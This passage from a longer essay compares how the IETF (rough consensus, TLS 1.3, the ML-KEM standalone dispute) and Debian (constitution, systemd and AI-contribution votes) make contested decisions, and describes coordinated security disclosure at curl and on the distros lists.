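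An IETF chair who declares rough consensus over a stubborn objector acts somewhat like the tie-breaker, but decides by weighing reasons instead of tossing a coin. This works only if the chair is neutral, and chairs usually work for companies that sell products. The model also leaves out the concessions that real working groups routinely make. Simcoe's own version includes them, and in it delay becomes excessive only when the parties' interests conflict and concessions involve losses.

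### Agreeing on IPv6 was the easy part

In 1994 the IETF chose a successor to the Internet Protocol after a long public comparison of rival proposals, much as the rebels of 1992 had wanted. The winning design, which descended partly from IP Address Encapsulation, became IPv6, with 128-bit addresses. It took decades to spread. In Russell's timeline, IPv6 was defined in 1996 and carried about 1% of internet traffic in 2013. By 2024, more than 40% of Google's users reached its services over IPv6.

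Few people opposed IPv6 in those years, but a computer with only an IPv6 address can't directly exchange data with one that has only an IPv4 address. A network that switched early had to pay to run both protocols and gained little until others followed. Meanwhile, engineers found ways to put many computers behind one IPv4 address, which made waiting cheaper. In 1983, ARPA had forced a similar change by cutting off those who hadn't switched. By the time IPv6 was ready, thousands of independent companies ran the internet, and nobody could impose a deadline.

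## Encryption standards at the IETF

The IETF cannot make anyone adopt its encryption standards, just as it could not make anyone switch to IPv6. It can publish a secure design or decline to publish a weak one, but companies can still use the weak one. Even so, it has made several decisions meant to protect internet users in general, sometimes against the wishes of governments and large companies.

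### Wiretaps and mass surveillance

In the late 1990s, IETF engineers were working on telephone calls over the internet. Many countries require phone companies to build in a way for the police to listen to calls, so the engineers debated whether internet standards should include one too, on a mailing list and at a meeting in Washington in November 1999. In RFC 2804, published in May 2000, the IAB and the IESG announced that the IETF would not consider requirements for wiretapping when it wrote standards. They reasoned that wiretapping laws differ from country to country and that an international body was the wrong place to settle them. They also argued that an interception feature makes a protocol more complicated, and so less secure, even where nobody uses it.

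The refusal covered only the IETF's own standards. RFC 2804 also encouraged people who built interception systems to publish how they worked, so that others could find the weaknesses. Engineers at Cisco did this in 2004 with RFC 3924, which describes the company's interception system but is not a standard. The distinction between documenting a method and endorsing it mattered again 20 years later.

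In June 2013, newspapers began reporting on documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents showed that the NSA and its British counterpart were collecting internet traffic on a huge scale. At the IETF's Vancouver meeting that November, participants hummed strongly in favor of treating this as an attack. Stephen Farrell and Hannes Tschofenig wrote up the position as RFC 7258, which the IETF published in May 2014. They used "attack" in its technical sense, meaning that a designer has to treat anyone who records everybody's traffic as an adversary, whatever the motive. People who write a standard must now be able to explain how they considered mass surveillance and, where it is relevant, justify their choices.

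RFC 7258 created no inspectors or penalties. Farrell and Tschofenig wrote that making networks unmanageable would be unacceptable, and they expected the right balance to emerge over time. Network operators soon complained that their networks were becoming harder to manage.

### Why TLS 1.3 dropped static keys

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts web traffic. When a browser connects to a server, the two need to agree on a secret. Older versions of TLS let the browser choose a random number, encrypt it with the server's public key and send it over. Only the server's private key could decrypt it. But a server usually kept the same private key for months or years, so an eavesdropper who had recorded its traffic and later got hold of the key could read all of it.

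The main alternative is ephemeral Diffie-Hellman, in which both sides create new keys for each connection and then delete them. Someone who later steals the server's long-term key cannot use it to decrypt old conversations, a property called forward secrecy. TLS 1.2 supported both methods, but the working group removed the static one from the drafts of TLS 1.3 in 2014.

Banks relied on static keys for routine monitoring. They copied encrypted traffic inside their data centres to monitoring machines, which used the servers' private keys to decrypt it and look for fraud, break-ins and faults. In September 2016 Andrew Kennedy, of a technology group that represented large US banks, asked on the TLS mailing list for static keys to be restored. The cryptographer Kenny Paterson replied that the working group was trying to build a more secure internet, and that the banks were late because static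 keys had been dropped about a dozen drafts earlier.

They were late because few of them had been taking part. The mailing list was open to anyone, but a bank that buys its network equipment has little reason to follow years of email about protocol design. As with the early Ethernet standard, many of the organisations the decision affected had not sent anyone.

In 2017 the network operators returned with a formal proposal, written by the cryptographer Matthew Green, the former IETF chair Russ Housley and others. A server would reuse one Diffie-Hellman key for many connections and share it with the monitoring machines. The messages would look the same as in normal TLS 1.3, so existing browsers would still work. Opponents, including Farrell, objected that this would also make it hard for users to tell that someone else could read the connection. Nothing in the design would limit its use to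 data centres.

The TLS working group debated the proposal in Prague in July 2017. Participants were divided, and the chairs found no consensus to adopt it. A revised version, which would have required the browser to opt in openly to the monitoring, also failed to gain consensus in London in March 2018. The IETF published TLS 1.3 that August without static keys.

The operators lost partly because static keys had already been removed from the draft. When a room divides evenly, the group keeps what it has already agreed. If static keys had still been in the draft, the same split might have kept them there.

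### What it cost to leave

Supporters of monitoring took the idea to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which published a variant named Enterprise TLS in October 2018. It used a static Diffie-Hellman key, much as the 2017 proposal had. The IETF objected to the name, and ETSI changed it to Enterprise Transport Security in early 2019. The variant also received an entry in the main public catalogue of security flaws for lacking per-session forward secrecy.

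The dissenters lost fairly little by leaving. They gave up the TLS name, the IETF's approval and any prospect that mainstream software would support the variant by default. But ordinary browsers could still connect to their servers, so they kept interoperability, the main thing people usually lose when they fork a standard. Many companies didn't need the variant, since they could keep TLS 1.2 inside their own networks. In a draft guide of January 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described ways of monitoring traffic under TLS 1.3 itself, such as reusing a key for a limited time.

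The public web widely adopted the safer standard. The main browsers and some of the largest hosting companies turned it on by default, and in mid-2024 about 70% of the popular websites that the security firm Qualys surveys supported it. Nobody can count how many private networks use ETSI's variant, but it has had no visible effect outside them.

The IETF working group could therefore make forward secrecy the default, which most people never change, but could not force it on anyone. A server's owner can always hand over the contents of a conversation, whatever protocol carried them.

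### One lock or two

A large quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve method that most TLS 1.3 connections use to establish a shared secret, a weakness the protocol's designers knew about. No such computer exists yet, but an eavesdropper can record traffic today and decrypt it when one does. NIST ran a public competition for replacements and in August 2024 published a standard for ML-KEM, a method that experts expect to resist attacks by quantum computers.

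In the exchange, the browser creates a pair of keys and sends the public one to the server. The server uses that key to produce a random secret and an encrypted copy of it, and sends back the copy. The browser decrypts the copy with its private key, so both sides have the same 32-byte secret.

IETF participants disagree over whether TLS should offer ML-KEM alone or only in a hybrid with an elliptic-curve method. In a hybrid, an attacker has to break both methods to read the conversation. The usual hybrid pairs ML-KEM with X25519, which increases the browser's part of the exchange from 1,184 to 1,216 bytes, less than 3%.

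Suppose the chance that someone breaks ML-KEM while a recorded conversation is still sensitive is *p*, and the chance that someone breaks X25519 in that time is *q*. If the two are independent, the chance of exposure is *p* with ML-KEM alone and *p* × *q* with the hybrid. With invented figures of 5% for *p* and 10% for *q*, the hybrid cuts the risk from 5% to 0.5%. If *q* is 90%, the risk falls only to 4.5%. Adding X25519 therefore reduces the risk a lot now, but will reduce it very little once quantum computers can break X25519.

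The two sides differ over what to publish for now, but they agree on more than the tone of the debate suggests. Muhammad Usama Sardar, who pressed for more analysis of the draft, argues in *Analysis of Hybrid Key Exchange and Standalone ML-KEM in TLS 1.3* (2026) that hybrids are preferable until a powerful quantum computer exists. Supporters of the standalone option also describe hybrids as transitional.

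Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer and the draft's most persistent opponent, thinks *p* is far from negligible. In *Complaint to IESG regarding a declaration of consensus* (2026), he calculates that 48% of the 69 designs that entered NIST's competition in 2017 have since been broken. One of them, SIKE, protected tens of millions of real TLS connections in an experiment before researchers found an attack that takes 11 seconds on some of its larger keys. The connections stayed safe against ordinary computers only because the experiment had paired SIKE with an elliptic-curve method.

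Bugs in ML-KEM software are another reason for caution, and some supporters of standalone ML-KEM accept this. John Preuß Mattsson of Ericsson, who wanted the standalone option for telecom networks, wrote in November 2025 that such bugs might at that time be a bigger risk than the threat quantum computers posed to X25519. He expected that to change within a few years.

### Would publishing it make people use it?

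The draft's author, Deirdre Connolly, is also one of the working group's three chairs, and stepped aside from judging consensus on it. Connolly's slides for the IETF list simplicity and US government rules among the reasons for a standalone option. The NSA's requirements for national security systems call for ML-KEM-1024, the largest version, and companies that sell to the government have to follow them. Mattsson's reason was more practical. Some old network equipment drops connections whose first message doesn't fit into one packet, and a message using the smallest version of ML-KEM does fit. By Mattsson's figures, a hybrid built on that version would fit as well, but nobody had standardised one.

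Most supporters argued that people would use ML-KEM alone anyway, not that it was the better choice for general use. The standalone versions already had numbers in the public registry of TLS options, and several software libraries supported them. Viktor Dukhovni, who works on email security software, argued in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* (2026) that reasons to choose a hybrid are not reasons to withhold a clear specification of the alternative. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, supports both but enables only the hybrid by default.

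Robert Relyea of Red Hat, another supporter, summed up the document's purpose as "If you must do this, this is how". Watson Ladd (2026) replied that the numbers in the registry were enough for that. Rich Salz (2026), who had opposed the draft in 2025, was defending Relyea's view of the IETF's job on the same cryptography list by July 2026. That view is also close to what RFC 2804 recommended for wiretapping systems.

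The cryptographer Tanja Lange objected that users will trust the IETF's reputation and treat an RFC as a recommendation, regardless of its registry entry (quoted on Bernstein's blog, cr.yp.to, 2026). An employee of Canada's cyber security centre had written in support of the draft because the centre planned to include standalone ML-KEM in its guidance. Lange saw this as a government waiting for an RFC so that it could advise people to abandon hybrids. The Canadian message doesn't go quite that far, but it does show that an official body cared whether the RFC existed.

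The registry marks the standalone versions "N" in its "Recommended" column. *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026) reproduces the definition, which says that "N" means the IETF has not evaluated the item and has made no statement about whether it is suitable. People on both sides called this "not recommended", which is a stronger claim. The group also discussed using "D", for discouraged. The hybrid has a "Y" and its own standards-track document, *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2026), which was completed in August 2026.

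Dukhovni is probably right that people would have used the standalone option even without an RFC, though publishing one will probably spread it a bit, as Lange argues. The danger is limited for now because both ends of a connection have to choose the standalone version, so a careless company can expose only its own traffic and its partners' traffic. By contrast, a developer who publishes the weights of a dangerous model can endanger people who never chose to use it.

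### Four rounds of counting

The working group considered the draft four times in 15 months, first to decide whether to adopt it as a group project and then in three last calls on whether to publish it.

| Round | Dates | Counts | Chairs' finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 1–15 April 2025 | Wouters: 23 for, 6 against, 1 ambivalent. Bernstein: 20 for, 2 conditionally for, 7 against | Consensus to adopt |
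| First last call | 5–26 November 2025 | No figures from the chairs | No consensus to publish |
| Second last call | 12–27 February 2026 | Bernstein: 21 for, 22 against | No finding, three points to resolve |
| Third last call | 24 June–8 July 2026 | Chairs: "roughly 7/10" in favour among selected participants | Rough consensus to publish |

Bernstein challenged the adoption decision three days after the chairs announced it, and later appealed to higher levels of the IETF. The complaint went back and forth for months. The IESG objected to one paragraph, Bernstein removed it, and the area director, Paul Wouters, rejected the new version for not following a required format. The IESG had issued its statement on the format on 1 October 2025, five days before Bernstein filed that version, and Bernstein says nobody had announced it. The IESG later refused a complaint because it consisted of a link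 to a website. The chairs also moderated Bernstein's messages to the list for 30 days for what they called disruptive behaviour.

On 1 November the IESG finally asked whether the chairs had been right about adoption, and gave the question to Wouters, who had already said publicly that they were. Wouters answered the same day in a review for the IETF (2025) that agreed with the chairs. Asking the same person was a poor way to handle an appeal, but the review was useful because it listed all 30 participants by name with their positions and went through the arguments one by one. Wouters wrote that nobody knew of a basic flaw in ML-KEM, that its selection had been public and international, and that without an RFC the IETF could not publish warnings where software developers would read them. Wouters had previously cited 67 responses to the adoption call, so the list also corrected the impression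 of how many people had taken part.

In *Complaint to IAB regarding a declaration of consensus* (2026), Bernstein argues that the chairs never gave each objection fair consideration and in effect replaced consensus with a majority vote. He also argues that the draft breaches RFC 7258. He believes that the NSA is trying to get the IETF to endorse weak encryption. The NSA previously promoted Dual EC, a standard for generating random numbers that contained a back door, and leaked documents described a large budget for influencing commercial encryption. This history is a good reason to check the agency's requests carefully, but it isn't evidence of a flaw in ML-KEM, and the opponents do not say they have found one.

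In December, Joseph Salowey (2025), one of the two chairs handling the draft, told the list that the first last call had produced no consensus to publish. The largest group wanted to publish the text as it stood, a significant number wanted changes, and a small but vocal group didn't want it published at all. The chairs asked for text explaining why people might prefer hybrids and promised to try again.

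During the draft's second last call, Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who studies protocols with formal mathematical models, asked the chairs to treat an objection as blocking. David Adrian, a supporter of the draft, answered that rough consensus "is not veto-based" (Kobeissi, 2026). Both had a point, since under RFC 7282 an objector has no veto but is owed an answer. Adrian also wanted the chairs to disregard people who repeated old arguments instead of discussing the new text.

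Bernstein counted 22 people against publication and 21 for it, and gave names, quotations and links so that anyone can check. The count is imperfect, since one opponent, Mattsson, said he would support the draft if the author removed its text on reusing keys, and one supporter is an anonymous person whose views Wouters passed on. But Bernstein estimates that about 20 of the opponents had fundamental objections that no rewording would resolve. The chairs gave no figures, and their announcement on 23 March did not indicate how many people opposed publishing the draft at all. It named three matters for the author to resolve: the reuse of keys, the text about preferring hybrids, and whether to explain the motivation for the draft.

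Repeated last calls favour a draft's supporters, because they need to succeed only once while opponents have to object every time. Yet a ban on second attempts would be worse, because authors would have no reason to address objections. In the third round, for example, Sardar said the new version had settled his technical objections, though he took no position on publication.

### "Roughly 7/10"

By the third last call, both sides were recruiting supporters. In *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, Andrew Lee (2026) urged readers of an outside cryptography list to take part and linked to instructions on Bernstein's website. Lee also complained that an NSA employee who had never posted to the TLS list before had written in support of the draft. Dukhovni thought the campaigns for "votes" from outsiders had badly damaged the process. On the same cryptography list, Peter Gutmann (2026),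 who had questioned several of the arguments for the draft, wrote that both sides had tried to stack the vote and that the IETF now votes in all but name.

On 6 July, Lange wrote that nobody had addressed any of her concerns. On 19 July, Salowey declared rough consensus. In *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (2026), the security consultant Marin Ivezic reports that supporters outnumbered opponents overall, but that Salowey did not rely on the raw numbers. The chairs put support at "roughly 7/10" among people who had taken part before or had shown expertise.

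Within hours Fabiana Da Pieve, who leads the European Commission's team on post-quantum cryptography, asked for the numbers behind the decision and the method for weighing responses. Bernstein lists her among the 22 opponents in February, so she was not neutral, but her request was reasonable. Salowey replied the next day that the emails were public and that rough consensus has no fixed threshold. The chairs did not intend to release further analysis of the numbers, weights or methods.

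The chairs had good reason to discount an organised campaign, but the remedy in RFC 7282 is to judge recruits by what they say. As far as the chairs have explained, they reached the figure of 7/10 by sorting people according to who they were. That method could have excluded someone new to the list with a strong argument and counted a regular with none.

They did act on at least one good argument. Jacob Appelbaum, who had opposed the draft in February, pointed out that in ML-KEM one side learns the exact random number the other side used. If the random number generator is poor, this could help an attacker predict its later output, much as researchers had shown with Dual EC. Salz and others replied that the problem was not specific to using ML-KEM alone, but the next version of the draft included a warning about it, along with the full definition of "N".

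The draft then went to the whole IETF. The IESG's *Last Call* (2026) invited comments until 13 August. The day before the deadline, Alexey Melnikov (2026), the security-area reviewer, raised no security concerns, given that the draft was informational and carried the "N", and left the question of consensus to others. By early November the draft was with the RFC Editor, who prepares documents for publication, which means the IESG had approved it despite the opposition. According to the IETF's record, the RFC will carry the standard statement that it represents the consensus of the IETF community.

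Bernstein's appeals concerned earlier steps and had not stopped it. The IAB denied the most recent one on 30 June. According to Ivezic, nobody had appealed against the July declaration itself by 1 August.

### A public record and a private judgement

The ML-KEM dispute was very transparent by the usual standards, and few governments or companies make decisions so publicly. Bernstein could count the positions taken in the second last call because each one was in a public archive with a name and a date.

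Anyone can read the emails from June and July, but outsiders cannot reproduce the chairs' figure of "roughly 7/10" without knowing whom the chairs counted as experienced or expert. Ivezic thinks the working group reached a defensible answer but still faults the chairs for publishing a fraction without explaining it. That criticism seems right. People could have argued with a bare judgement that the group had answered the objections, but a number implies a calculation, and the chairs declined to show one.

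The chairs have some reason to stay silent. A campaign could use an exact formula to work out how many people to recruit, and a list of participants whose views counted for less would start a new quarrel. Chairs can still state each main objection and explain why they consider it answered, as RFC 7282 recommends. Ivezic found no such account for the July decision.

The IETF has explained its decisions better in closely related cases. On 8 July 2026, the last day of the ML-KEM last call, the steering group approved a companion draft on ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant method for digital signatures. The IESG's *Document Action* (2026) gives a ratio of four to one in favour, briefly describes the main opinions and mentions both filed and threatened appeals. It doesn't explain the count either, but it at least shows what the argument was about. Wouters's review of the adoption call went further by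 naming everyone. Bernstein disputed that count too, but with the names available, the two sides differed over only a few people.

Even a full explanation would probably not have won over Lange or Kobeissi. They disagreed with the supporters about how much risk the IETF should appear to accept on behalf of users who will never read the registry. The losing side had to decide whether to trust the chairs' judgement on this. After the adoption call in April 2025, that side had to wait almost seven months and file repeated complaints before anyone in authority gave reasons for the decision.

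## Debian's constitution, votes and forks

Unlike the IETF, Debian has members, so it can hold a proper vote. It is a volunteer project that makes a free operating system, mostly by collecting programs that other people write and making them install and run reliably together. Anyone may use Debian or send in a correction, but only people the project has admitted as developers may vote. There were 1,045 developers in August 2026. Developers have voted on several questions that they had not settled in years of email discussion, including how the system should start up and whether contributors may use AI.

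### Rules on paper

Debian sets out its basic commitments in two documents. In the Social Contract, the project promises to put its users and free software first and not to hide problems. The Debian Free Software Guidelines list the licence terms Debian accepts. The constitution covers only who decides what. Developers ratified the first version in December 1998, and the current *Debian Constitution* is version 1.9 (2022).

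Debian's constitution leaves most decisions to whoever is doing the work. Each year the developers elect a project leader, who appoints delegates for jobs such as admitting new members but can't reverse the delegates' decisions. A Technical Committee of up to eight people settles technical disputes as a last resort, and needs a 3:1 majority to overrule a developer. The developers together can override the leader or the committee by a general resolution, which any developer can propose with five sponsors. Overriding the leader takes a simple majority, overriding the committee takes 2:1, and changing the constitution or the Social Contract takes 3:1.

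Nobody in Debian has to do any work, but developers must not actively obstruct a decision that followed the rules. A vote can therefore allow or forbid something, but it can't force a volunteer to work on it.

### A president and a constitution

Debian's constitution came out of a quarrel over a leader. In *The Emergence of Governance in an Open Source Community*, Siobhán O'Mahony and Fabrizio Ferraro (2007) studied the project from 1993 to 2006 using 48 interviews, 34 election platforms, 17,317 mailing-list messages and other records. Debian's founder left in 1996 and passed the project to a trusted colleague. The new leader began using the title "president" and started several reorganisations, and members persuaded him to withdraw from the project's first election. His successor led the drafting of a constitution that created a formal leadership position and limited its authority.

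Debian members said they wanted a hands-off leader, but no candidate who promised to be one ever won. From 1999 to 2006, the average share of a candidate's platform devoted to organisational matters rose from 37% to 73%.

O'Mahony and Ferraro also examined which of 815 developers belonged to the leadership team in 2003. The team included the leader, the secretary, the Technical Committee and a few others. Developers who maintained more packages (Debian's units of software) were no more likely to be on the team, and were less likely to be on it when other factors were held constant. Maintaining widely used packages did improve a developer's chances, as did meeting other developers in person. Debian developers sign each other's cryptographic keys when they meet, so the signatures can be used to count meetings. Team members had met 43 colleagues on average, while the average developer had met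 fewer than ten. Each additional colleague raised the odds of being on the team by about 5.6%. The paper gives a 56% increase for ten more colleagues, but the increases compound, so the figure should be about 73%.

The leadership team made up about 1% of the sample, roughly eight people, which is very few for a model with seven variables. Existing leaders may also have travelled to more meetings because of their posts. Still, the result fits the interviews and weakens the idea that people gain authority in open projects just by contributing code.

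### How Debian counts votes

Voters rank the options on the ballot, which always include a default, now called "None of the above". The project secretary discards any option that fails to beat the default by the required majority, then compares the remaining options in pairs. An option that beats each of the others wins.

Suppose 100 developers vote on a warning label for packages. Some want to require the label, some want to recommend it, and others want to leave the choice to each maintainer.

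| Voters | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Require | Recommend | None of the above | Leave free |
| 35 | Leave free | Recommend | None of the above | Require |
| 25 | Recommend | Leave free | None of the above | Require |

"Require" has the most first choices, but 60 voters rank it below "None of the above", so it drops out. "Recommend" beats "Leave free" by 65 to 35 and wins despite having the fewest first choices of the three. If each person could have voted for only one option, "Require" would have won even though most voters found it unacceptable.

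Sometimes the pairwise results form a circle. If A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 55 to 45, and C beats A by 52 to 48, the secretary ignores the weakest result, C's win over A, and A wins. If two options still tie, someone with a casting vote chooses.

The constitution also sets a quorum. At least 3*Q* voters must rank an option above the default, where *Q* is half the square root of the number of developers. With 1,000 developers, 3*Q* is about 47.4, so an option needs 48 such votes, less than 5% of the membership. If the membership grew fourfold, the quorum would only double. The quorum does little more than stop a handful of people from acting in Debian's name when few others vote.

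### The systemd dispute

When a computer starts, a program called the init system launches all the others. By early 2014, Debian's developers had been arguing for months about replacing Debian's init system, and the main candidates were systemd and upstart. Critics thought systemd did too many other jobs and feared that ordinary software would come to depend on it.

The argument went to the Technical Committee. Two attempts at a vote failed, as ZDNet's *Debian inches towards new init system decision amid fallout* reported, so the committee tried a simpler ballot that covered only the default system. Four of the eight members ranked systemd first. The other four preferred upstart to systemd, although two of them would have preferred further discussion (*Bug#727708*, 2014). On 11 February the chair, Bdale Garbee (2014), broke the 4–4 tie with a casting vote for systemd, which was also Garbee's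 first choice.

Further discussion would probably have added little. But a casting vote is a weak basis for a decision that affects everyone, and one committee member, Ian Jackson, had called for Garbee's removal as chair before the result was in. The committee had agreed in advance that a general resolution could replace its choice by a simple majority instead of the usual 2:1.

Matthew Vernon tried this in March but gave up because he did not get five sponsors (Corbet, 2014, *Debian init system general resolution withdrawn*). In October Jackson found the sponsors for a narrower resolution on whether other packages could require a particular init system, a question the committee had declined to rule on. Developers could vote to forbid such requirements in general, recommend that packages support several init systems, leave the decision to each maintainer, or declare that Debian's procedures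 were working adequately and no resolution was needed.

The fourth option won. Debian's *General Resolution* (2014) shows it beating the recommendation by 280 to 180 and Jackson's proposal by 323 to 147. More people voted than in any earlier general resolution. In *on perceived hysteria and silent sanity* (2014), the developer Stefano Zacchiroli took this as evidence that a loud minority had made Debian look far more divided than it was. He seems right about people's trust in the procedures, but the ballots are less reassuring on the question itself. Voters preferred recommending support for several systems to leaving the choice to maintainers, by 251 to 172, yet by declining to rule they largely left it to maintainers anyway.

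Debian also lost some of its most experienced people to the dispute, which neither the casting vote nor the general resolution had made less exhausting. Joey Hess, who had sponsored the winning option, left the project that November, shortly after writing that this was "not a decision-making process that will yield a high-quality distribution", as ADTmag (2014) reported. Three of the committee's eight members resigned that month. In *Resigning from the TC*, Colin Watson (2014) blamed burnout and denied that he was responding to recent arguments. Russ Allbery felt unable to help with Debian's governance and said he was at times "making it worse", according to *Russ Allbery Leaves the Debian Technical Committee*. Jackson resigned the day after voting closed.

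### What Devuan achieved

Before the vote, the Veteran Unix Admins had threatened to fork Debian if it let packages depend on systemd, according to CIO's *Meet Devuan, the Debian fork born from a bitter systemd revolt*. One developer, Marco d'Itri, replied in *My position on the "init system coupling" General Resolution* that Debian welcomes forks. On 27 November, the Veteran Unix Admin collective (2014) announced a fork named Devuan, backed by one named Debian developer and two anonymous ones. They hoped to have it ready at about the same time as Debian's next release, which came out in April 2015. Devuan's release came out in May 2017.

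Devuan is still active and released version 6.0 in November 2025 (Rudra, 2025, *Systemd-Free Debian, Devuan Version 6.0 "Excalibur" is Available Now*). This version contains almost everything new in Debian 13 apart from systemd, and the next will be based on Debian 14 (heise online, *Devuan GNU+Linux "Excalibur"*). Devuan's developers therefore rely on Debian for most of their software and concentrate on the part they disagree with. This sensible arrangement has given people who dislike systemd a working alternative for years, but it hasn't changed Debian's default.

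The question about packages came back because the 2014 vote hadn't answered it. Gunnar Wolf, in *GR vote* (2019), thought it understandable that the project couldn't reach closure the first time. In December 2019 developers chose among seven options. The winning option lets maintainers use systemd's features as they see fit and leaves the work of supporting alternatives to the people who want them. It beat a more strongly pro-systemd option by 207 to 185, according to Debian's *General Resolution* (2019).

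An option requiring packages to work without systemd, unless their authors had designed them only for systemd, lost to further discussion by 214 to 173. In 2014, Jackson's somewhat similar proposal had beaten further discussion by 241 to 212. Opposition to systemd had probably faded as people got used to it, though the two proposals were worded differently and some opponents had left. Debian took almost six years after the casting vote to adopt a clear rule.

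### Is a model free without its training data?

Free software needs source code so that people can study and change it. What counts as the source of an AI model is less obvious, since the weights alone are enough to adjust a model but not to rebuild it. The Open Source Initiative had already adopted a definition of open source AI that doesn't require all the training data, and Debian had to decide how its own guidelines applied.

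Mo Zhou (2025), a Debian developer, asked for help with a draft resolution in February 2025 and formally proposed it in April. Under the proposal, models released without their original training data or program would not meet Debian's free software guidelines, even if they had a free licence, and so couldn't go into "main", the core section of Debian's archive. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) lists eight sponsors for the proposal.

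Zhou's proposal never reached a vote. Debian limits the discussion of a resolution to three weeks, or four if the leader extends it, because members had tired of months-long debates. On 5 May Zhou wrote that the proposal was mature but possible rivals were not, and Zhou did not want to leave their supporters so little time. Three days later Zhou withdrew it, saying that the community was underprepared and that a vote would be less convincing without other options. In *Withdrawing my option*, Sam Hartman (2025) also withdrew a competing proposal, which lacked enough sponsors anyway, to make an accidental vote less likely.

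Zhou might well have won by pressing on. The withdrawal left Debian without a rule it could have used, but a win over opponents who hadn't had time to write down their position would have been easy to dispute. Debian's members had also seen in 2014 that a question can linger long after a vote that doesn't really answer it.

### The 2026 vote on AI-written contributions

In February 2026 Lucas Nussbaum opened a separate discussion in Debian with a draft resolution to allow contributions written with AI. Thorsten Glaser proposed instead that anything made with a model be considered no more free than the model itself. Another participant objected that this would ban the Linux kernel, Python and everything that depends on them. The debate mostly died down without a vote, according to *Debian decides not to decide on AI-generated contributions*, a report by the Linux news site LWN.

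It returned in July, this time with eight proposals. Voting ran from 15 to 28 August, and Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) gives these results:

| Option | Above – below "None of the above" | Against the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Ban AI-written contributions in the Social Contract | 144–257 | 115–287 |
| Allow them with conditions, including disclosure | 267–139 | 148–203 |
| Reject AI as far as practical | 176–230 | 127–272 |
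| Accept AI in Debian-specific work, with labelling | 259–146 | 115–232 |
| **Responsible use (winner)** | 281–126 | – |
| Discourage AI but leave it to contributors | 276–133 | 130–210 |
| Disallow AI output but allow AI as an aid | 213–192 | 139–251 |
| Discourage AI because of its effect on the climate | 225–176 | 154–244 |

Under the winning text, Debian neither endorses nor prohibits generative AI. Contributors must understand, review and test whatever they submit, and they are responsible for it as if they had written it themselves. They are encouraged to disclose AI use but don't have to. The closest rival proposal was stricter about disclosure, though it too said only that contributors "should" disclose.

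The ban needed a 3:1 majority because it would have changed the Social Contract, but it failed to win even a simple majority. Its supporters had conceded that enforcement could be difficult and that they would rely on developers' good faith. The ban would also have exempted the outside projects whose programs Debian packages, so Debian would still have received AI-written code from them.

More surprisingly, 213 voters ranked the seventh option, which would have kept AI-written text and code out of direct contributions, above "None of the above", and only 192 ranked it below. If it had been the only proposal and people had voted the same way, Debian would now have a rule against AI output. But voters preferred the winning option to it by 251 to 139. This supports Zhou's decision to wait for rival proposals. A fair result depends on somebody proposing the option that most people would prefer,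 and Debian makes that fairly easy by requiring only five sponsors.

### What a count can settle

Debian publishes the ballots after a vote, and since 2022 it has left out voters' names. Anyone can recompute the result, and voters can confirm that their own ballots were included. The IETF's chairs offered no such check when they reported support of "roughly 7/10" for the ML-KEM draft. The losing side can also see from a count how large it is. Supporters of the AI ban know that 144 developers preferred it to no resolution, which is far from enough to win but too many to dismiss as a few troublemakers.

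The drawback of voting is that the strength of an objection doesn't affect how much it counts. In Resnick's example, five engineers with an unanswered objection could hold up a proposal supported by a hundred people. In a Debian vote they would lose by 100 to five, however good their objection was. Debian reduces this risk by making the Technical Committee wait until attempts at consensus have failed before deciding, and by allowing at least one week, and normally two, for discussion before a vote on a general resolution. Packing the vote is also harder than at the IETF, because the leader's delegates decide who becomes a developer.

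A resolution applies only to Debian. It can keep a model out of the project's archive, but anyone can still download the model elsewhere. Members who lose a vote can leave with all the code, as Devuan's founders showed, and Debian doesn't try to stop them. Such a split does little harm when the argument is about how a computer starts, but if AI developers voted to withhold a dangerous model, an outvoted member could still publish it.

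## Keeping security flaws secret until they are fixed

Debian promises in its Social Contract not to hide problems, and its bug database is open to everyone. Yet when someone finds a serious security flaw, Debian's security team may keep it secret for days. Most large open projects do the same, because a public report would show attackers where to look before users could protect themselves. In the usual arrangement, called coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the developers privately and everyone who knows keeps the flaw secret until a fix is ready. The agreed period of secrecy is called an embargo. Embargoes are the clearest case of open communities agreeing to hold back something dangerous and mostly succeeding.

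### From private report to public fix

curl is a free program and library for transferring data over the internet, and it runs on a huge number of phones, cars and servers. Under curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, someone who finds a serious flaw reports it on HackerOne, a website for private security reports, where only the reporter and a small security team can read it. The team investigates and either confirms the report or rejects it with reasons. It then writes a fix in a private copy of the code, drafts a public advisory and assigns a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in the main international catalogue.

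No more than seven days before the release, the team sends the draft and the fix to a private mailing list of operating-system distributors. Many people get curl from a distributor rather than from the project. If the project released the fix before distributors had it, attackers could study it while those people were still waiting for an update. In the last 48 hours before the release, the team moves the fix into the public code for final tests. The team then releases the new version and the advisory, and distributors can release their updates at the same time. Afterwards, the project publishes every report it received, valid or not.

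In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced on 7 October that the project had brought its next release forward by a few weeks because of one serious flaw. Users knew when to update, but the project kept the details of the flaw secret until the release on 14 October.

A developer could abuse this system by never fixing anything, so finders usually set a deadline after which they publish whether or not the flaw is fixed. Ninety days became the most common choice after Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, adopted it in 2014. For most of that time, only the finder and the developers know about the flaw. The distributors learn about it near the end, and many more people then have to keep it secret.

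### The distributors' list

Two private mailing lists, distros and linux-distros, serve the people who package Linux and similar systems. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* gives their rules. An embargo may last at most 14 days, and Openwall, the security project that runs the lists, prefers fewer than seven. (curl's policy gives seven as the list's limit, which is stricter than the actual rule.)

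A distribution can join the private list only if it has users outside its own organisation and at least a year's public record of releasing security fixes within ten days of disclosure. It must also help with the list's work. Someone already on the list, or an established member of Openwall's public security list, must vouch for the person who will receive the messages. Openwall discusses applications in public.

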